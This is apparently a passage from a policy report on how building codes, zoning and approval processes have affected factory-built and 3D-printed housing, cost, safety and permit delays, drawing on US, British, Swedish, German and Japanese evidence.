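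Two other explanations concern the business itself. In *Dueling Curves*, Vahsholtz, a former consultant and manager in the industry, blames the volatility of American housing. A site builder can lay off crews when orders stop, but a factory owner still has to pay for the factory. In *Finance and Factory-Built Housing*, Jensen (2023) followed homes in Texas from plant to dealer to buyer. Manufacturers there lend dealers the money to stock their lots, and Jensen finds evidence that some use this hold over dealers to restrict supply and keep prices up. That would help explain why output has stayed low through two decades of housing shortage, though not why it collapsed in 1974.

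There is surprisingly little evidence that zoning holds back manufactured housing. HUD researchers scored states on how permissive their laws were toward manufactured homes. Potter compared these scores with construction and found that the more permissive states built no more of the homes. In 2004 Washington State required its towns to regulate manufactured homes much like site-built houses, and shipments did not noticeably change. California has some of the most permissive laws but builds manufactured homes at half the national rate. These comparisons are crude because land prices and incomes differ between states, and a town may obey a state law but find other ways to keep the homes out. Still, they suggest that removing one barrier has little effect while others remain.

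### Katerra and the British factories

More recent factory builders had much more money. Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion, largely from the Japanese investor SoftBank. It tried to do everything itself, from designing buildings and making wall panels to building whole apartment blocks. When it filed for bankruptcy in Texas in June 2021, it did not name building codes as a cause. It blamed the pandemic's effect on construction, the insolvency of its lender Greensill Capital, and its inability afterwards to get the bonds that guarantee a contractor will finish a job.

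Katerra's account of its own bankruptcy is not neutral, and it leaves out poor management. But the company had good reason to blame regulators if it could, and it did not. The rules had also allowed for its cross-laminated timber. Katerra's timber factory was in Spokane Valley, Washington, one of the first states to accept tall timber buildings, and another company, Mercer, bought the plant within months and kept it in business.

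In Britain, the insurer Legal & General announced in May 2023 that it would stop production at its modular housing factory near Leeds. Ilke Homes, which had received about £60 million from the government's housing agency, went into administration, a form of insolvency, at the end of June. Both companies blamed planning delays, along with the pandemic in Legal & General's case and inflation in Ilke's. In January 2024, a House of Lords committee wrote to the housing secretary, criticising the government for investing public money in the sector without a coherent strategy. The committee had also heard that cautious insurers and warranty providers were holding modular builders back.

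British planning permission decides whether a site may have houses on it, which makes it closer to American zoning than to a building code. The building regulations in England are already largely performance-based, so the firms needed a steady supply of sites rather than a new code. Planning delays hurt a factory more than they hurt an ordinary builder because, as in the slump of 1974, the plant and its permanent staff cost nearly as much when idle. Approval rules can therefore damage factory production even if they don't mention factories. How much they hurt these firms is uncertain, because the companies also had high costs and were already losing money when interest rates rose.

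### A house like any other in Sweden

In Sweden, by common estimates, factories supply the main parts of more than four-fifths of detached houses. The country has one national building code, which is largely performance-based. A house still needs a municipal permit, but since 2015 national law has barred municipalities from adding their own technical requirements. A manufacturer can also have a building component certified once for use anywhere in the country.

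National uniformity can't fully explain the difference between Sweden and the United States, because American manufactured homes have a national code too. The Swedish code has no separate category for factory-built houses. They are subject to the same rules and eligible for the same mortgages as houses built on site, and a neighbour may not know which is which. In the United States, the national code came with a separate legal status, to which lenders and zoning boards could attach their own conditions.

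The Swedish case is weak evidence that the country's rules caused factory building to spread. Sweden's house factories date back to the first half of the twentieth century, long before the present code, and plentiful timber and cold winters also helped them. Prefabrication has not made Swedish houses especially cheap, so a country that copied the rules might get more factory-built houses without getting much more affordable ones.

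On the American and British evidence, building codes deserve only a limited share of the blame for the slow spread of factory-built housing. Codes that varied from place to place held back factories in the 1960s, and they still reduce modular builders' savings from volume. But the largest fall in American factory housing began before the federal code took effect, and was mostly due to credit and demand. Land-use rules probably did more harm than building codes, especially by making orders irregular, although the state comparisons do not show how much more.

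### The steel frame

The federal code's effect on the design of the homes is much easier to see. *Removing the Permanent Chassis Requirement for Manufactured Homes* (Young and Chang, 2026) describes the chassis as a metal frame 10 to 12 inches deep, which raises the house off the ground and makes it difficult to add a basement or a second storey. The chassis was meant to let owners move the house, but they move fewer than 7% of these homes. Even so, for half a century a manufacturer who left it out could not sell under the federal code and had to meet state and local codes instead. The federal definition of a manufactured home let a factory ship one design nationwide, but it also kept that design close to a trailer.

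HUD could not drop the permanent-chassis requirement altogether, because the chassis was part of the 1974 law's definition of a manufactured home. In June 2026 it proposed exempting the upper sections of multi-storey homes (Williams, 2026, *HUD would permit multi-story manufactured homes without a permanent chassis*). Congress then removed the requirement through the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which the House had passed by 358 votes to 32 and which became law on 11 July 2026 without the president's signature (Orrick, 2026, *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president's signature*). Sequeira (2026), in *Cheaper manufactured homes could be having a moment*, cites estimates that this could save $5,000 to $10,000 a home. One owner of manufactured-home communities plans to put two-storey homes on its existing lots.

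The change still has to go through the usual slow rulemaking. HUD needs new standards for the structure of chassis-free homes and for how crews lift, transport and anchor them. In its *Next Generation Manufactured Housing Action Plan*, published in October 2026, HUD says it will wait for an advisory committee's recommendations before it begins rulemaking, and it gives no date for either step. The plan also proposes a performance-based federal code for buildings with five or more homes, which could give modular apartment builders their first national market.

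Many states copied the old federal definition, which required a chassis, into their own laws, and about 30 may need to amend them. Each state must certify by July 2027 that it treats homes with and without a chassis alike, or by July 2028 if its legislature meets every two years. North Carolina, though slow with its building code, was among the first three states to update its definition, according to Sequeira. Its legislature replaced the old wording with a reference to the federal definition, so state law will automatically follow future changes to it.

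## How 3D-printed houses are approved

A concrete printer makes a house's walls at the building site, replacing the framing crew or the masons. Other trades still build the foundation and roof and install the windows, plumbing and wiring. Since the printer usually works outdoors on a different lot each time, a state inspector can't check and label the walls in a factory, as happens with modular homes before they are trucked to the site.

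### How a printer builds a wall

The builder starts with a computer model of the house. Software cuts the model into horizontal slices and turns each one into a path for a nozzle. The nozzle lays a strip of concrete, called a bead, along the path, then rises and lays the next bead on top.

Home Innovation Research Labs, a subsidiary of the home builders' association, wrote *3D Concrete Printed Construction Systems Part 2* (2023) for HUD. The study reports that the most widely used printers carry the nozzle on a frame that stands over the whole house. A typical frame weighs about 19 tons, and one leading printer needs three operators and a quality inspector.

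Crews build an ordinary concrete wall by pouring wet concrete into a mould called formwork, which holds it until it hardens. A printed wall has no formwork, so the mix must be fluid enough to pump but stiff enough, minutes later, to carry the next layer. If the printer waits too long between layers, or the sun dries the surface, the layers bond less well and the wall is weaker at that height. Two walls of the same mix can therefore differ in strength because the printer ran at different speeds.

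Steel is also harder to place in a printed wall. In a cast wall, crews tie steel bars into a cage and pour concrete around it, but a printer's nozzle can't pass through the cage. Builders instead lay steel flat between the layers, or drop vertical bars into hollow parts of the wall and fill them afterwards, though some leave the bars out. In Newport News, Virginia, a printer made by Black Buffalo 3D built what HUD calls the first printed structural walls without bars or fill.

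American codes have rules for cast concrete and for concrete blocks laid in mortar, but a printed wall is neither. Fabbaloo's *Building Codes and Regulation May Determine the Future Growth*, a trade article, notes that those rules assume known ways of placing steel. Inspectors also can't easily tell cosmetic cracks from structural ones. *Navigating the Digital Chain in Concrete 3D Printing* (2024) proposes scanning the finished wall and comparing it with the computer model. A scan would show sagging or cracks, but probably not a poor bond inside the wall.

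### The approvals written for printed walls

In 2018 the Texas company ICON got a permit for a very small 3D-printed house in Austin, before any American standard for 3D-printed construction existed. According to HUD, virtually all 3D-printed buildings in the United States up to late 2023 went through case-by-case approval as alternative methods of construction.

AC509, a set of acceptance criteria that ICC-ES proposed in 2019, was the first attempt to spare builders from having to prove their walls again each time they built. According to the International Code Council, it covered only the walls of one-storey, single-family houses. In February 2021 Black Buffalo 3D (2021) announced that it had worked with ICC-ES to extend the criteria to taller buildings. The company received an evaluation report under them in October 2022. Pro Builder's *Black Buffalo receives full code approval for 3D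 Construction-structural walls* (2022) says the approval covers the company's own printers and a particular mix, for walls up to 40 feet high. ICON's wall system followed in June 2023. According to *ICON Sets Standard and Receives Acceptance Criteria for 3D Printed Walls*, which Bauguess (2023) wrote on the company's behalf, ICON had led changes to the criteria beforehand.

So the companies that had to pass the test helped write it. They probably knew more about printed walls than anyone else, but a newcomer with a different method has to pass a test based on their methods. Reading it is also expensive, because the International Code Council charges $1,000 for the August 2023 edition of AC509.

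The testing company UL issued a broader standard, UL 3401, in 2019 and revised it in 2022. It applies to printed floors, roofs and beams as well as walls, and to plastics as well as concrete. According to WABO's *3D printed building construction*, a handout for building officials in Washington State, an evaluation under the standard covers the printer, the printing process, the material, quality control and production records, and the results go into a proprietary report. UL says the aim is to confirm that a company's equipment, material and process consistently produce building elements as sound as the samples first tested. The first company evaluated was Mighty Buildings, a Californian firm that printed with a plastic composite instead of concrete.

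UL 3401 entered the model codes through Appendix AW of the 2021 International Residential Code, which became Appendix BM in the 2024 edition. NAHB's *Legal Considerations to Entering 3D Printed Construction* (2022) calls the appendix one of the first attempts to deal with the legal questions that printing raises. An appendix normally has no force unless a state or city adopts it along with the main code.

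The newest document is ICC 1150, a standard for designing and building printed concrete walls. The International Code Council advertised for committee members in January 2023, and the committee first met that October. The draft went through several rounds of public comment, the last of which closed in January 2026, according to the council's *3D Automated Construction Technology for 3D Concrete Walls Consensus Committee*. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the process, approved the standard on 15 July 2026, three and a half years after the call for members.

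An evaluation under AC509 produces a report on one company's product, while ICC 1150 gives any engineer rules for designing a printed wall. Building Safety Journal's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026), an article by the International Code Council, which publishes the standard, lists its requirements for the bond between layers, the placement of steel and the connections to floors and roofs. The standard covers only limited earthquake loads, which may make it less useful on the West Coast. It has no legal force until a code refers to it, but a local official can already accept it as evidence for an alternative-methods approval.

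### Who has adopted the appendix

No reliable count exists of the places that use Appendix AW or BM. The International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) lists the edition of each code that a state uses, but not the appendices. A count would have to rely on local codes, which differ a lot.

Liberty Hill, a small city near Austin, adopts Appendix AW by name in its city code. Austin's draft of *§ 25-12-241 International Residential Code* includes Appendix BM, and the City of Austin (2025) announced in April that its council had adopted the 2024 codes. The Kenai Municipal Code, in Alaska, adopts the 2021 Residential Code and its appendices, except for portions the city deletes, so Kenai may have rules for printed houses without having specifically considered them. Boulder County, in Colorado, adopts twelve of the model code's appendices but not the one on printed houses.

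California is one of two large western states that have held back from adopting the 3D-printing appendix. In August 2024, the California Department of Housing and Community Development's *45-Day Initial Statement of Reasons* proposed leaving it and most other appendices out of the state's residential code, while keeping the one on straw-bale houses. If the proposal stood, the state's code freeze will probably keep the printing appendix out until 2031.

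The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to 3D-printed building construction* would have required the state to adopt Appendix BM and then move the rules into the main body of its 2027 code. By late February 2026, the state's building code council had listed the bill as dead in its SBCC Bill Status Report (2026). Builders in both states can still seek approval for individual projects, and the company Emergent has built three printed houses in Northern California.

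### From test wall to occupied house

Montana's approval of printed walls in 2022 started with laboratory tests in another state. Apis Cor, a Florida printing company, hired outside laboratories to compare its printed walls with concrete block walls. The comparison was useful because if a printed wall is at least as good as a block wall, a designer can use it wherever the code allows block, without any new rules.

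Tim Stark, a contractor in Billings, filed Apis Cor's specifications and test reports with Montana regulators, according to Connected World's *Meeting Code Here and Beyond*. They accepted printed walls as an equal replacement for concrete block. *Montana becomes first U.S. state to approve 3D printing in construction* (Fabris, 2022) describes this as the first broad approval by any state.

The decision approved the wall, but each house still has to go through the usual steps from permit to certificate of occupancy. At plan review, the official can now treat the wall much like a block wall. An inspector has to see the steel before concrete covers it, which means visiting while the printer is running or between stages of the job.

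The joints between a printed wall and the rest of the house can leak even if the wall is sound. For the HUD study, the researchers bought a test wall from Black Buffalo and fitted ordinary windows and doors to it. Water leaked in around the window, which failed a standard test, and around the door frame. The fixes were simple, such as filling the gaps with concrete, foam or sealant. But an evaluation report on the strength of a printed wall doesn't cover whether the windows will keep out rain.

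### Germany and Japan

Germany's first printed house, a two-storey building in Beckum, opened in 2021. The construction company PERI printed it with the same kind of Danish machine it later took to Texas. The house needed an individual approval, which German law allows for building methods that no standard or general approval covers. A state authority grants this approval for one specific project, based on expert tests.

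American builders were also getting approvals one project at a time in 2021, so the main difference is who decides. In Germany it is a state authority that handles unusual projects from a whole region, while in most of the United States it is a city or county official who may never have seen a printed wall. Germany also has a national institute that can issue general approvals, which serve roughly the same purpose as American evaluation reports.

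Japan has had a similar problem. Fabbaloo's *Building Codes Continue to Challenge Adoption of Construction 3D Printing Technologies* relays a report that Onocom, a Tokyo company, printed a small cylindrical building in ten days. Japanese law requires a separate certification procedure for structures made only of mortar, no matter how quickly they are printed.

### Few houses and unproven savings

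In October 2023, HUD put the number of completed and occupied printed buildings in the United States at fewer than 20. The total has grown since, mainly because ICON and the home builder Lennar printed the walls of about 100 houses at Wolf Ranch, a development north of Austin. A rough guess for 2026 is a few hundred printed homes nationwide. American builders complete about a million single-family houses a year.

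In 2021 the International Code Council repeated an industry claim that ICON could print a home's walls in less than a day for under $4,000. But HUD concluded that nobody could accurately determine the cost of a printed house, because too few had been built, each used a different method, and the companies kept their figures confidential.

Several of the known costs are high. A printer starts at about $800,000, or $8,000 a house if a builder uses it for 100 houses. That is twice what ICON was said to charge for the walls. The equipment can also require 5 to 10% more land. Printing takes fewer workers than framing or laying block, but they may earn more. The walls are also only part of the cost of a house. Some early projects received public money, including a $500,000 grant for a house in Richmond, Virginia, so their completion does not show that printing is profitable.

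HUD's *3D Concrete Printed Construction Systems Part 1* (2023) drew on a survey of 305 home builders. About 70% preferred to hire a printing subcontractor, so another company would have to buy the printer. Home Innovation Research Labs found that builders would also want equipment and materials that are easy to get, a reputable supplier that offers a guarantee, and homes that stay dry.

Economics probably limits printing more than approval does. Builders had legal ways to put up printed houses from 2018, and the two leading American companies had evaluation reports by mid-2023, yet few houses were printed. Approval still adds to the cost, especially for a company that builds only a few houses. Easier approval might have brought enough orders to lower the price, but there is no market without that burden to compare with.

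### Approving a process

Unlike a steel beam, a printed wall does not exist yet when an official approves it, so the official has to rely on how it will be made. UL therefore evaluates the printer, the mix and the company's procedures together. The evaluation is little evidence about a different combination, so a company that changes its mix or machine may need new tests. Makers of AI medical devices face a similar problem when they update their software.

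The need for retesting can discourage improvement. HUD thought it might be premature to standardise printing because companies were still reformulating their materials quickly. A company with a better mix may keep using the approved one to avoid the cost and delay of testing. That would steer the technology towards whatever worked when the first companies ran their tests. But waiving the tests would defeat the purpose of approval, since a modest change in the mix or the printing speed can weaken the bond between layers.

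Testing parts of the process separately could reduce the burden. LATICRETE's *3DP Material Approved by ICC-ES* announces an evaluation report for two mortars that the company sells to the printing industry. A printer owner who buys one already has evidence about the material, but still has to show that the machine lays it properly. ICC 1150 also allows proprietary materials if tests show equivalent performance.

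It is unknown how much retesting has slowed or steered the technology so far. Most of the public evidence on approvals is company announcements, and the companies keep their mixes and test results largely private. The houses are also too few and too new to show whether walls that passed the tests will last for decades.

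## Comparisons and surveys: what codes did to innovation and safety

In the 1960s, thousands of local governments decided separately whether to permit small changes to the American house, such as plastic drainpipe and factory-assembled plumbing. Economists have used the differences to work out who blocked these changes and what that cost. Too few 3D-printed houses exist to make a similar comparison between towns that accepted them early and towns that resisted them.

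### Why some towns accepted new methods sooner

In 1970 Charles Field and Francis Ventre surveyed 1,100 communities for an association of city managers to see whether local codes prohibited any of 14 materials and methods that a national commission had identified as innovative. The model codes usually allowed all 14, but according to Listokin and Hattis, many communities prohibited some, including places that had nominally adopted a model code.

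Oster and Quigley (1977), in *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, used a 1970 cross-section of jurisdictions to study which places permitted each of four innovations and when they had begun to. They tested whether the differences followed the characteristics of local building firms, labour unions, building officials and housing demand. The education of the chief building official, the extent of unionisation and the relative size of local building firms all made a difference.

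*The Diffusion of Innovation in the Residential Building Industry* (Koebel, Papadakis and colleagues, 2004), a study for HUD, reports that places accepted cost-saving changes more readily where the chief official had more education and better professional contacts, and where local building firms were large. Heavily unionised places and wealthy places accepted them less readily.

Most of this makes sense given who gains. *Market Power and Regulation*, an article on the politics of building codes, explains that builders usually benefit from liberal codes because these reduce construction costs and the need for union labour, while a carpenters' union benefits from blocking changes that save carpenters' time. The public pays little attention because codes are obscure and technical. That leaves officials between two organised interests, and officials who can read a test report have less need to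 rely on either. The effect of wealth is more surprising, since rich consumers usually buy new things first. Koebel and colleagues suggest that wealthy buyers may consider traditional methods better, or that wealthy towns use strict rules to keep poorer people out.

The results show who controlled approval, but they don't measure how long the codes delayed innovation, because a delay shared by every town would not appear as a difference between towns. *Local Building Codes and the Use of Cost-Saving Methods* (Duke, 1988), a staff report to the Federal Trade Commission, gives an example. Plastic pipe for drains and vents had been available for 18 years before any model code association approved it, and the Federal Housing Authority had accepted it six years before any of them did.

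A code can also permit a method that builders don't use. In a 1996 paper that Koebel and colleagues rate highly for its methods, Blackley and Shepard studied which builders adopted innovations and found that unionisation had no effect. The two results are compatible if unions kept some methods out of local codes but few local builders wanted those methods anyway.

### From local codes to model codes

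The local control over building codes that Oster and Quigley studied was already disappearing. The share of cities using a model code rose from about 47% in 1964 to about 87% in 1970, and was 97% in Duke's 1981 sample of 162 cities. The federal government had made adopting a model code a condition of urban renewal money, and updating a locally written code was expensive. New York City spent $1.5 million on a complete revision between 1965 and 1968, while a town could adopt the latest model code for a few hundred dollars.

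Courts also pushed towns towards the model codes. In 1965 Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused permits for factory-made houses from Kingsberry Homes, partly because their roofs used three-eighths-inch plywood instead of half-inch. Kingsberry sold across a large region and could not afford to change its production for one county, so it sued. After extensive testing of both sides' methods, the court found the thinner plywood equivalent and the county's rule unreasonable.

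Field and Ventre had noticed that a local code specifying lumber favoured the local lumber yard over a distant maker of concrete modules. Model codes weakened that local advantage, but they also meant that a manufacturer who wanted to keep out a rival product needed to win only one national vote.

### The plastic conduit vote

Electrical conduit is the tubing that protects wires inside walls and floors. It was traditionally steel, but by the late 1970s manufacturers were also offering a version made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC) plastic. All the model building codes used the rules on conduit in the National Electrical Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association. A technical panel recommended allowing plastic conduit in the 1981 edition, and the association's members were to vote on it at their 1980 annual meeting.

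Anyone could join the association and vote. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel interests, and together they recruited about 230 new members to vote against the proposal. Allied alone signed up 155 people, including sales agents, employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed them at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

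Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued under antitrust law and won a jury verdict. Allied argued that its actions amounted to lobbying for a law, which American antitrust law protects, because so many states and cities adopted the electrical code. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in June 1988, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, because the association was a private body, some of its members had a financial interest in restricting competition, and Allied had voted on the decision as well as trying to persuade others.

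The vote was a case of capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it. According to Duke, the next edition, in 1984, allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of up to three floors, and the 1987 edition allowed it in all buildings. The packed meeting delayed the product by at least one code cycle, and by two in taller buildings. The extra delay for taller buildings may have been partly justified. The steel makers argued that burning PVC gives off toxic fumes, which would matter most where people take longest to get out.

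The same tactic would not work in the final vote on the International Building Code, which is open only to government members. Less blatant influence is harder to detect and often legal, so court cases are weak evidence of how common capture is. In *Regulatory Implementation*, a review of how officials apply building rules, May (2005) cites a national survey in which 13% of building officials volunteered that their own jurisdiction had experienced outright corruption within ten years.

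### What builders told the surveys

In 1975 Field and Steven Rivkin argued in *The Building Code Burden* that codes stifled new ways of building. According to May, 69% of the home manufacturers they had surveyed named codes among the top three problems limiting innovation, and no other problem scored higher.

Nearly thirty years later Koebel and colleagues got a much milder answer. They analysed questionnaires from 247 home builders, a sample that deliberately included extra firms with a record of trying new products. Asked whether codes make it difficult to use new products, 27% agreed and 36% disagreed. More builders agreed that new products generally cost more than the ones they already used (49%) or that subcontractors don't want to adapt to them (42%).

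The builders then rated the problems with one product they had adopted. About 67% called its initial cost important. Uncertainty over zoning rules and building codes ranked near the bottom, at 26%, but 48% gave a high rating to the problem of getting building inspectors to accept the product. Koebel and colleagues concluded that builders had more trouble with how officials apply the code than with its content.

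The change since 1975 may be partly real, because a single set of national model codes had begun to replace the three regional ones. But the two surveys also covered different groups. Field and Rivkin questioned manufacturers, who needed approval in many towns at once. Koebel's 247 builders included only one maker of modular homes and none of homes built to the federal code. Most were small firms, and 86% worked in a single local market, where a builder soon learns what the inspector wants.

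A follow-up study, *Characteristics of Innovative Production Home Builders* (Koebel and Cavell, 2006), supports this explanation. It surveyed companies that built at least 200 homes a year. They were more likely than small builders to think that codes impede innovation, and the largest of them were also the most innovative. Firms that try new things most often are presumably refused most often.

### Legal methods that builders didn't use

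Duke looked at what builders did when the code allowed a cheaper method, rather than at what they blamed in surveys. He compared six cost-saving techniques that the model codes permitted with a 1981 survey of builders' practices.

About two-thirds of the builders used a newer way of supporting the roof, such as factory-made trusses 24 inches apart, which could save about $575 on a small two-storey house. About a quarter used plastic panels instead of ceramic tiles around the bathtub. Only 6% spaced the studs in load-bearing walls more widely, although that saved about $125, and about 5% used pre-assembled bathroom plumbing, which saved $50 or less.

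Duke attributes this to many buyers preferring the older methods. Roof trusses take up attic space, closer studs make a stiffer house, and some people like tiles. Builders of expensive houses used four of the six techniques less often than other builders. Large builders, who could spread the set-up costs over many similar houses, were more likely to use the new roofs, pre-assembled plumbing and wider stud spacing.

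Many builders ignored cheaper methods that were legal, which weakens any claim that a method is rare because the code prohibits it. However, Duke acknowledged that he had checked the wording of the codes but not whether each local inspector would accept the technique, so some builders may have given up on a method because they expected an argument. His six techniques were also familiar and already approved, so they provide little evidence about products still awaiting approval.

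Later work on innovation in housing also gives codes a modest role. *Overcoming Barriers To Innovation in the Home Building Industry* (2005), from PATH, HUD's technology partnership with the building industry, groups its findings under risk, fragmentation, education and preferences. A marketing researcher with 30 years in construction concluded that removing barriers only partly explains why new technologies become mainstream (Home Innovation Research Labs, 2024). Competition also matters, since builders seemed to adopt better methods after a housing slump because buyers had become choosier.

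### What codes cost, compared with zoning

Listokin and Hattis reviewed fifty years of estimates of what codes add to the price of a new house. They ranged from about 1% to more than 200%, and the highest came from interviews with builders, one of whom blamed codes for a 250% increase in Ohio. The more careful statistical work produced estimates of 5% or less.

At the low end, Richard Muth and Elliot Wetzler estimated that local codes raised the price of new houses by at most 2%, after allowing for features such as the number of bedrooms. Eli Noam used the data from Field and Ventre's 1,100 communities and weighted each prohibition by how much it cost builders. He estimated that houses in a town with all 14 prohibitions cost 4.9% more than the national average. Noam also found, in agreement with Oster and Quigley, that towns with expensive houses and strong unions adopted stricter codes.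 Because high prices also lead to strict codes, a simple comparison of strict and lenient towns would overstate how much the codes raise prices.

Zoning and other land-use rules probably cost more than building codes. In a 1978 study, Stephen Seidel attributed about $1,000 of the cost of a $50,000 house to restrictive building codes and about $5,000 to excessive zoning and subdivision requirements. More than a thousand Minnesota developers, builders and housing organisations later ranked codes below zoning as an obstacle. Listokin and Hattis considered codes a high priority for research but not the highest, and warned that most of the good statistical work was already out of date.

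Economists studying the industry's poor productivity have also concentrated on land-use rules. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and two colleagues show that homes built per American construction worker rose quickly from 1940 to 1970 and then fell sharply. They argue that land-use controls limit the size of projects, which keeps building firms small and gives them less reason to invest in new methods. Firms are smaller where the controls are stricter, and larger firms produce more homes per worker.

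That fits Duke's finding that large builders used more of the new techniques. It does not prove that land-use rules caused the fall in productivity after 1970, because energy prices, environmental rules and much else changed at the same time. But the timing counts against differing local codes as the main cause, since most cities had switched to model codes by 1970, before productivity began to fall.

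These estimates leave out the possible loss from methods that were never developed. Noam's 4.9% is the cost of prohibiting 14 methods that already existed. If manufacturers never developed another method because they expected trouble with approval, no town had it, and comparing towns could not reveal the loss. HUD describes one way this could happen. A new material can take more than three years to develop, and a new edition of the code may make it unusable in that time.

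Codes have held back the repair of old buildings more visibly. Under a rule once common in American cities, an owner who spent more than a set share of a building's value on renovation had to bring the whole building up to the standard for new construction. A New Jersey nonprofit had to widen a staircase that was three-quarters of an inch too narrow. In 1998 the state replaced this system with a code whose requirements increase with the extent of the work. Renovation spending rose from $179 million in 1997 to $287 million in 1999. The economy was also booming, so the code can't account for the whole increase. A more careful study by Raymond Burby and colleagues found a moderate effect across several jurisdictions.

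### Hurricanes and wildfires

In 1982 the economists Peter Colwell and James Kau wrote that no body of evidence showed that building codes improved health or safety. Two decades later, Listokin and Hattis tabulated 14 studies of codes, none of which had weighed the costs against the benefits. Natural disasters have since provided better evidence, because they hit old and new houses at the same time.

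After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Florida replaced its patchwork of local codes with a strict statewide one, which took effect in the early 2000s. Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done compared ten years of insured wind losses for houses built before and after the change. They estimated in 2018 that the code reduced losses by as much as 72% and saved about six dollars for every dollar it added to the cost of building. The main doubt is that age may explain some of the difference, since houses built under the new code were also newer and roofs weaken with age under any code. The savings also depend on how many storms strike, and the ten years included the very destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005.

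Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower matched wildfire damage inspections to property records to compare houses of different ages that the same fire had reached. California had tightened its rules for fire-prone areas after the 1991 Oakland fire and again in 2008. A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40%. They found no similar improvement in newer houses in places without such codes, which suggests that the codes, and not just the houses' age, made the difference. It remains unclear whether the rules are worth their cost where fires are rare, since most houses will never face one.

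Baylis and Boomhower also found that a house built to the code protects the houses next door, because it is less likely to catch fire and spread it to them. This is a reason to require fire-resistant building instead of leaving the choice to buyers, who have little reason to pay for their neighbours' safety.

The cost of a safety rule can harm people. James Hammitt and colleagues estimated in 1999 that a rule adding $150 to the cost of a new American home would cause between 2 and 60 premature deaths, because families would have less to spend on other things that keep them healthy and builders would replace unsafe old houses more slowly. The range is wide, but it means a rule has to save a reasonable number of lives to do any good. Experts also change their minds about which rules are excessive. For example, Seidel's 1978 list of unnecessary requirements included smoke detectors.

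Approving a product too early can also do harm. A kind of insulated exterior cladding worked well on commercial buildings, and some local codes then allowed it on houses. House builders left the sealing to their painting subcontractors, who had no training in it, and water got in. Nobody noticed until homeowners found rot and mould. Testing the cladding on real houses first might have prevented this, so delaying approval is not always harmful.

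### Energy codes and the shape of houses

The evidence on energy codes is more mixed. California adopted its first energy rules for houses in 1978. *Residential building codes do save energy* uses hourly electricity records from 158,112 California houses in 2012 and 2013. Houses built from 1980 to 1982 used on average 13% less electricity for cooling than those built from 1975 to 1977. Engineers had predicted a similar saving when the state introduced the code. However, the houses were about thirty years old by then, and the two groups may have differed in their owners or later renovations. The figure also covers only cooling.

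Bruegge, Deryugina and Myers (2019) compared California homes near the borders between climate zones, where houses a short distance apart can fall under rules of different strictness. An earlier version of the study, covering more than 185,000 homes, found no detectable change in energy use per square foot, but total energy use fell because builders responded to stricter rules by making houses smaller. The final study found that the energy use of a typical home fell only in the second-lowest of five income groups. Low-income buyers got fewer bedrooms and their homes lost value, while high-income buyers' homes gained value.

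The two results don't necessarily conflict. The first measures what happened when a code appeared, and the second measures the effect of making a code stricter than a neighboring jurisdiction's. Initial codes may have captured the cheapest savings, such as basic insulation.

The border study is also an unusually clear example of steering. The code was meant to make houses more efficient, but in part it made them smaller. *Building Codes and Market Change* (Hudson 2018) describes a similar surprise. Once builders had made houses more airtight to save energy, the codes began to require mechanical ventilation. The share of new homes with a whole-house system roughly doubled in seven years, from about 16% in 2010, but most of the growth was in simple systems that don't recover heat from the air they expel, because these were the cheapest way to meet the requirement.

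Hudson, who works for the home builders' research laboratory, thinks that codes normally follow the industry. A few builders try something, manufacturers make it affordable, it spreads, and the code then makes the remaining builders adopt it. If so, a code speeds up the last stage of adoption even if it slowed the first. For example, when builders were asked how they would meet a higher standard for walls, they predicted that they would mostly use thicker studs to make room for more insulation, and more than 40% of new homes now have thicker studs. The code set a target for the wall, and the industry chose the method that changed its habits least.

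### Why the surveys and the statistics disagree

The manufacturers Field and Rivkin surveyed ranked codes as their top obstacle, while in the best price comparisons codes account for 5% or less of a house's cost. The results differ partly because the survey and the price comparisons measure different things. Codes can make a method very hard to get approved and still add little to the cost of the average house, particularly if the method would have saved only $50.

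The surveys are biased in both directions. Koebel and colleagues thought that firms with no interest in new technology were the least likely to have returned their questionnaire, so the answers come mostly from builders who had got new products approved. Companies that went bankrupt while waiting for approval are also missing, so the surveys may understate how much codes held back innovation. They may also overstate it, because a manufacturer with disappointing sales may find it easier to blame the code than the product.

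Memory and self-interest also distort survey answers. Martín, in *Response to “Building Codes and Housing”*, argues that surveys measure perceptions more than processes. He cites a colleague's review of failed inspections in one Arizona city, which found that by far the most common reason for failure was that the builder had requested the inspection before the work was ready. This caused the same delay as an unreasonable inspector would have, and a builder answering a survey a year later might well blame the inspector.

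The statistics usually record which code a town has adopted, not how its officials apply it. May shows that building departments range from strict, by-the-book enforcement to helping developers through the process. A comparison based on the text of the code treats towns with the same code as identical, so it probably understates the effect of the officials. More than three-quarters of the home builders May surveyed in western Washington called inconsistent requirements and inspections an obstacle to complying with the code. One Phoenix-area builder told Martín that many developers would prefer strict, predictable enforcement to enforcement that was often lax but varied.

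## How long permits take, and why

Permit records are a more reliable guide to delays than builders' complaints about slow officials, which rely on memory. But the dates in those records can't show on their own whether an approval took two years because the office was slow, the building was complicated or the applicant sent in poor drawings. The useful studies try to separate these causes.

### Los Angeles, project by project

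*Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) covers 2,677 apartment projects that received permits from the City of Los Angeles between January 2010 and November 2022. Approval took 652 days on average, measured from the developer's first application to either the planning or the building department until the city issued the building permit. Construction took another 863 days for the projects that had finished.

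To account for differences in difficulty, they estimated how approval time varied with a project's height, floor area and number of homes, whether the homes were for people on low incomes, and which reviews it went through. Size mattered surprisingly little, and an extra storey was associated with about four more days. Projects that needed no special permission from the planners were approved 197 days sooner than otherwise similar ones, while a hearing at the City Planning Commission was associated with 193 extra days. A full environmental report was associated with 504 extra days, though only 28 projects needed one.

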